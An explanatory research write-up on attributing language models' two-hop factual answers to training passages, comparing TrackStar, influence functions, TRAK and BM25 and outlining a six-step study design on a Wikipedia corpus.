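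Word overlap favours BM25 here, as it does in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. The right passage usually names both the subject and the answer, whereas each premise of a two-hop question names only one of them.

TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 when it ranked the right sentences among only 300 distractors per question to 0.001 when it ranked all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. Good results from a small set of candidates, including most of those with invented facts, may not carry over to a full corpus.

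#### A possible first premise

Chang and colleagues also classified the top ten passages. For facts that C4 mentions 100 to 1,000 times, almost 40% stated the fact and another 40% or so matched at least part of one entity's name. Chang and colleagues describe some of TrackStar's remaining apparent misses as multi-hop reasoning. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top-ranked passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam.

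This passage looks like a first premise, with Amsterdam as the bridge entity and "Dutch" as the answer. TrackStar ranked it first among 365 million passages. But this single example does not show where a passage linking Amsterdam to the Dutch language would rank. The model could also have guessed "Dutch" from the man's name, or learned it from a page that states his native language.

Another of their examples shows how easily a name match can be mistaken for a premise. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", perhaps because the first name is Ethiopian. The top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. This passage and the Amsterdam passage each match only part of what a direct source would contain, but only the Amsterdam passage gives a fact that could help a reader work out the answer.

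### Wording, layers and model size

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, the first large study of this kind, had already reported surface matches. It covered models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the influential texts became more abstractly related to the output as models grew. According to the online explainer *Influence functions why what and how*, the top texts for smaller models tend to share short runs of words with the query, while those for larger models share a theme, sometimes across languages.

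Chang and colleagues found that as their models grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages more often stated the fact in question, which seems to point the other way. The two results are compatible, since a passage can state a fact in different words or another language. For two-hop questions, though, they suggest different rankings. Premises should rise if larger models rely more on sources that state facts, but documents about families and birthplaces in general could push them down if the models rely more on thematic similarity.

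Anthropic's summary of its 2023 study adds that influence spreads fairly evenly across layers on average. For particular queries, though, it can concentrate in a few layers, with the first and last layers capturing detailed wording and the middle layers capturing broader themes. Document A's gradient may overlap with the query gradient in only a few layers, so a two-hop study should record scores for each layer as well as the total.

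### How to run a two-hop study on an open corpus

A two-hop study needs a corpus that researchers can search completely and a model small enough to retrain many times. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia set-up is a reasonable starting point. Their experiments took 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs.

1. **Build the chains.** T-REx, the dataset behind Chang and colleagues' questions, links 1.2 million facts to the Wikipedia sentences that state them, with an average of 2.5 sentences per fact. A chain joins two facts when the object of one is the subject of the other. Each bridge entity should appear in only one chain, so that removing a premise does not damage another chain. Very common answers such as "France" are unsuitable because they appear alongside almost everyone.

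2. **Screen out direct statements.** Delete every document that names the subject and the answer together. The search has to cover whole documents, because a sentence about the marriage may be followed by "He was born in Lunmark." It also has to cover alternative names, adjectives such as "Dutch" and other languages, since Ruis and colleagues found answers to English questions in Portuguese, French and Spanish passages. A page that names Ada Quill, her husband and his birthplace may be the best source for both premises, so the researcher must check that each fact still has a source after the deletions. If too few sources remain, the chain has to go.

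3. **List the candidate premise documents.** This takes two lists per premise. The list for removal should be broad and include every remaining document that names both entities of the fact. If it misses a source, the model can still learn the fact, and the premise will wrongly seem unnecessary. The list for judging the rankings should be narrow and include only documents that state the fact. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%, so people should check this list.

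4. **Train the model and select chains.** Apply the same checks for knowledge and guessing as for invented chains. Few chains will pass. Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model knew about 20% of the facts it had a fair chance to learn, so it might know both facts in roughly 4% of chains. If it joined them as often as Llama 3.1 70B did in Kim and colleagues' test, which is optimistic for such a small model, 10,000 chains would give about 150 usable ones. The study would have to start with many more.

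5. **Remove the premises and retrain.** Rotate the chains through the same four versions of the corpus as in the design for invented chains, with several random seeds for each. For comparison, remove equal numbers of documents that mention the same entities without stating the facts. Keep the chains where losing either premise changes the answer.

6. **Rank the documents.** Run each attribution method on the model trained with both premises, and measure both-premise recall, for which one document per premise is enough. Ideally the method should rank the whole corpus. A cheaper option is to add each chain's premises to a fixed sample, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, but this flatters the ranks. If the sample is a twentieth of the corpus, a document that ranks 10th in it would rank about 180th in the full corpus.

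Selecting chains in steps 4 and 5 would favour facts with few sources, because removing those sources has the clearest effect. The results would therefore be less informative about facts that appear on thousands of pages.

Chang and colleagues' model is too large to retrain, but their extra training step offers a partial check. A researcher could train the finished model for one step on a candidate for document A and see whether the correct answer to the two-hop question becomes more likely. A step on another document about Ada Quill that doesn't mention her marriage would show how much of the change comes from her name alone. If only the marriage document made the answer more likely, that would be evidence that the model uses the marriage to answer the question. No change could mean that the model had already learned about the marriage well.
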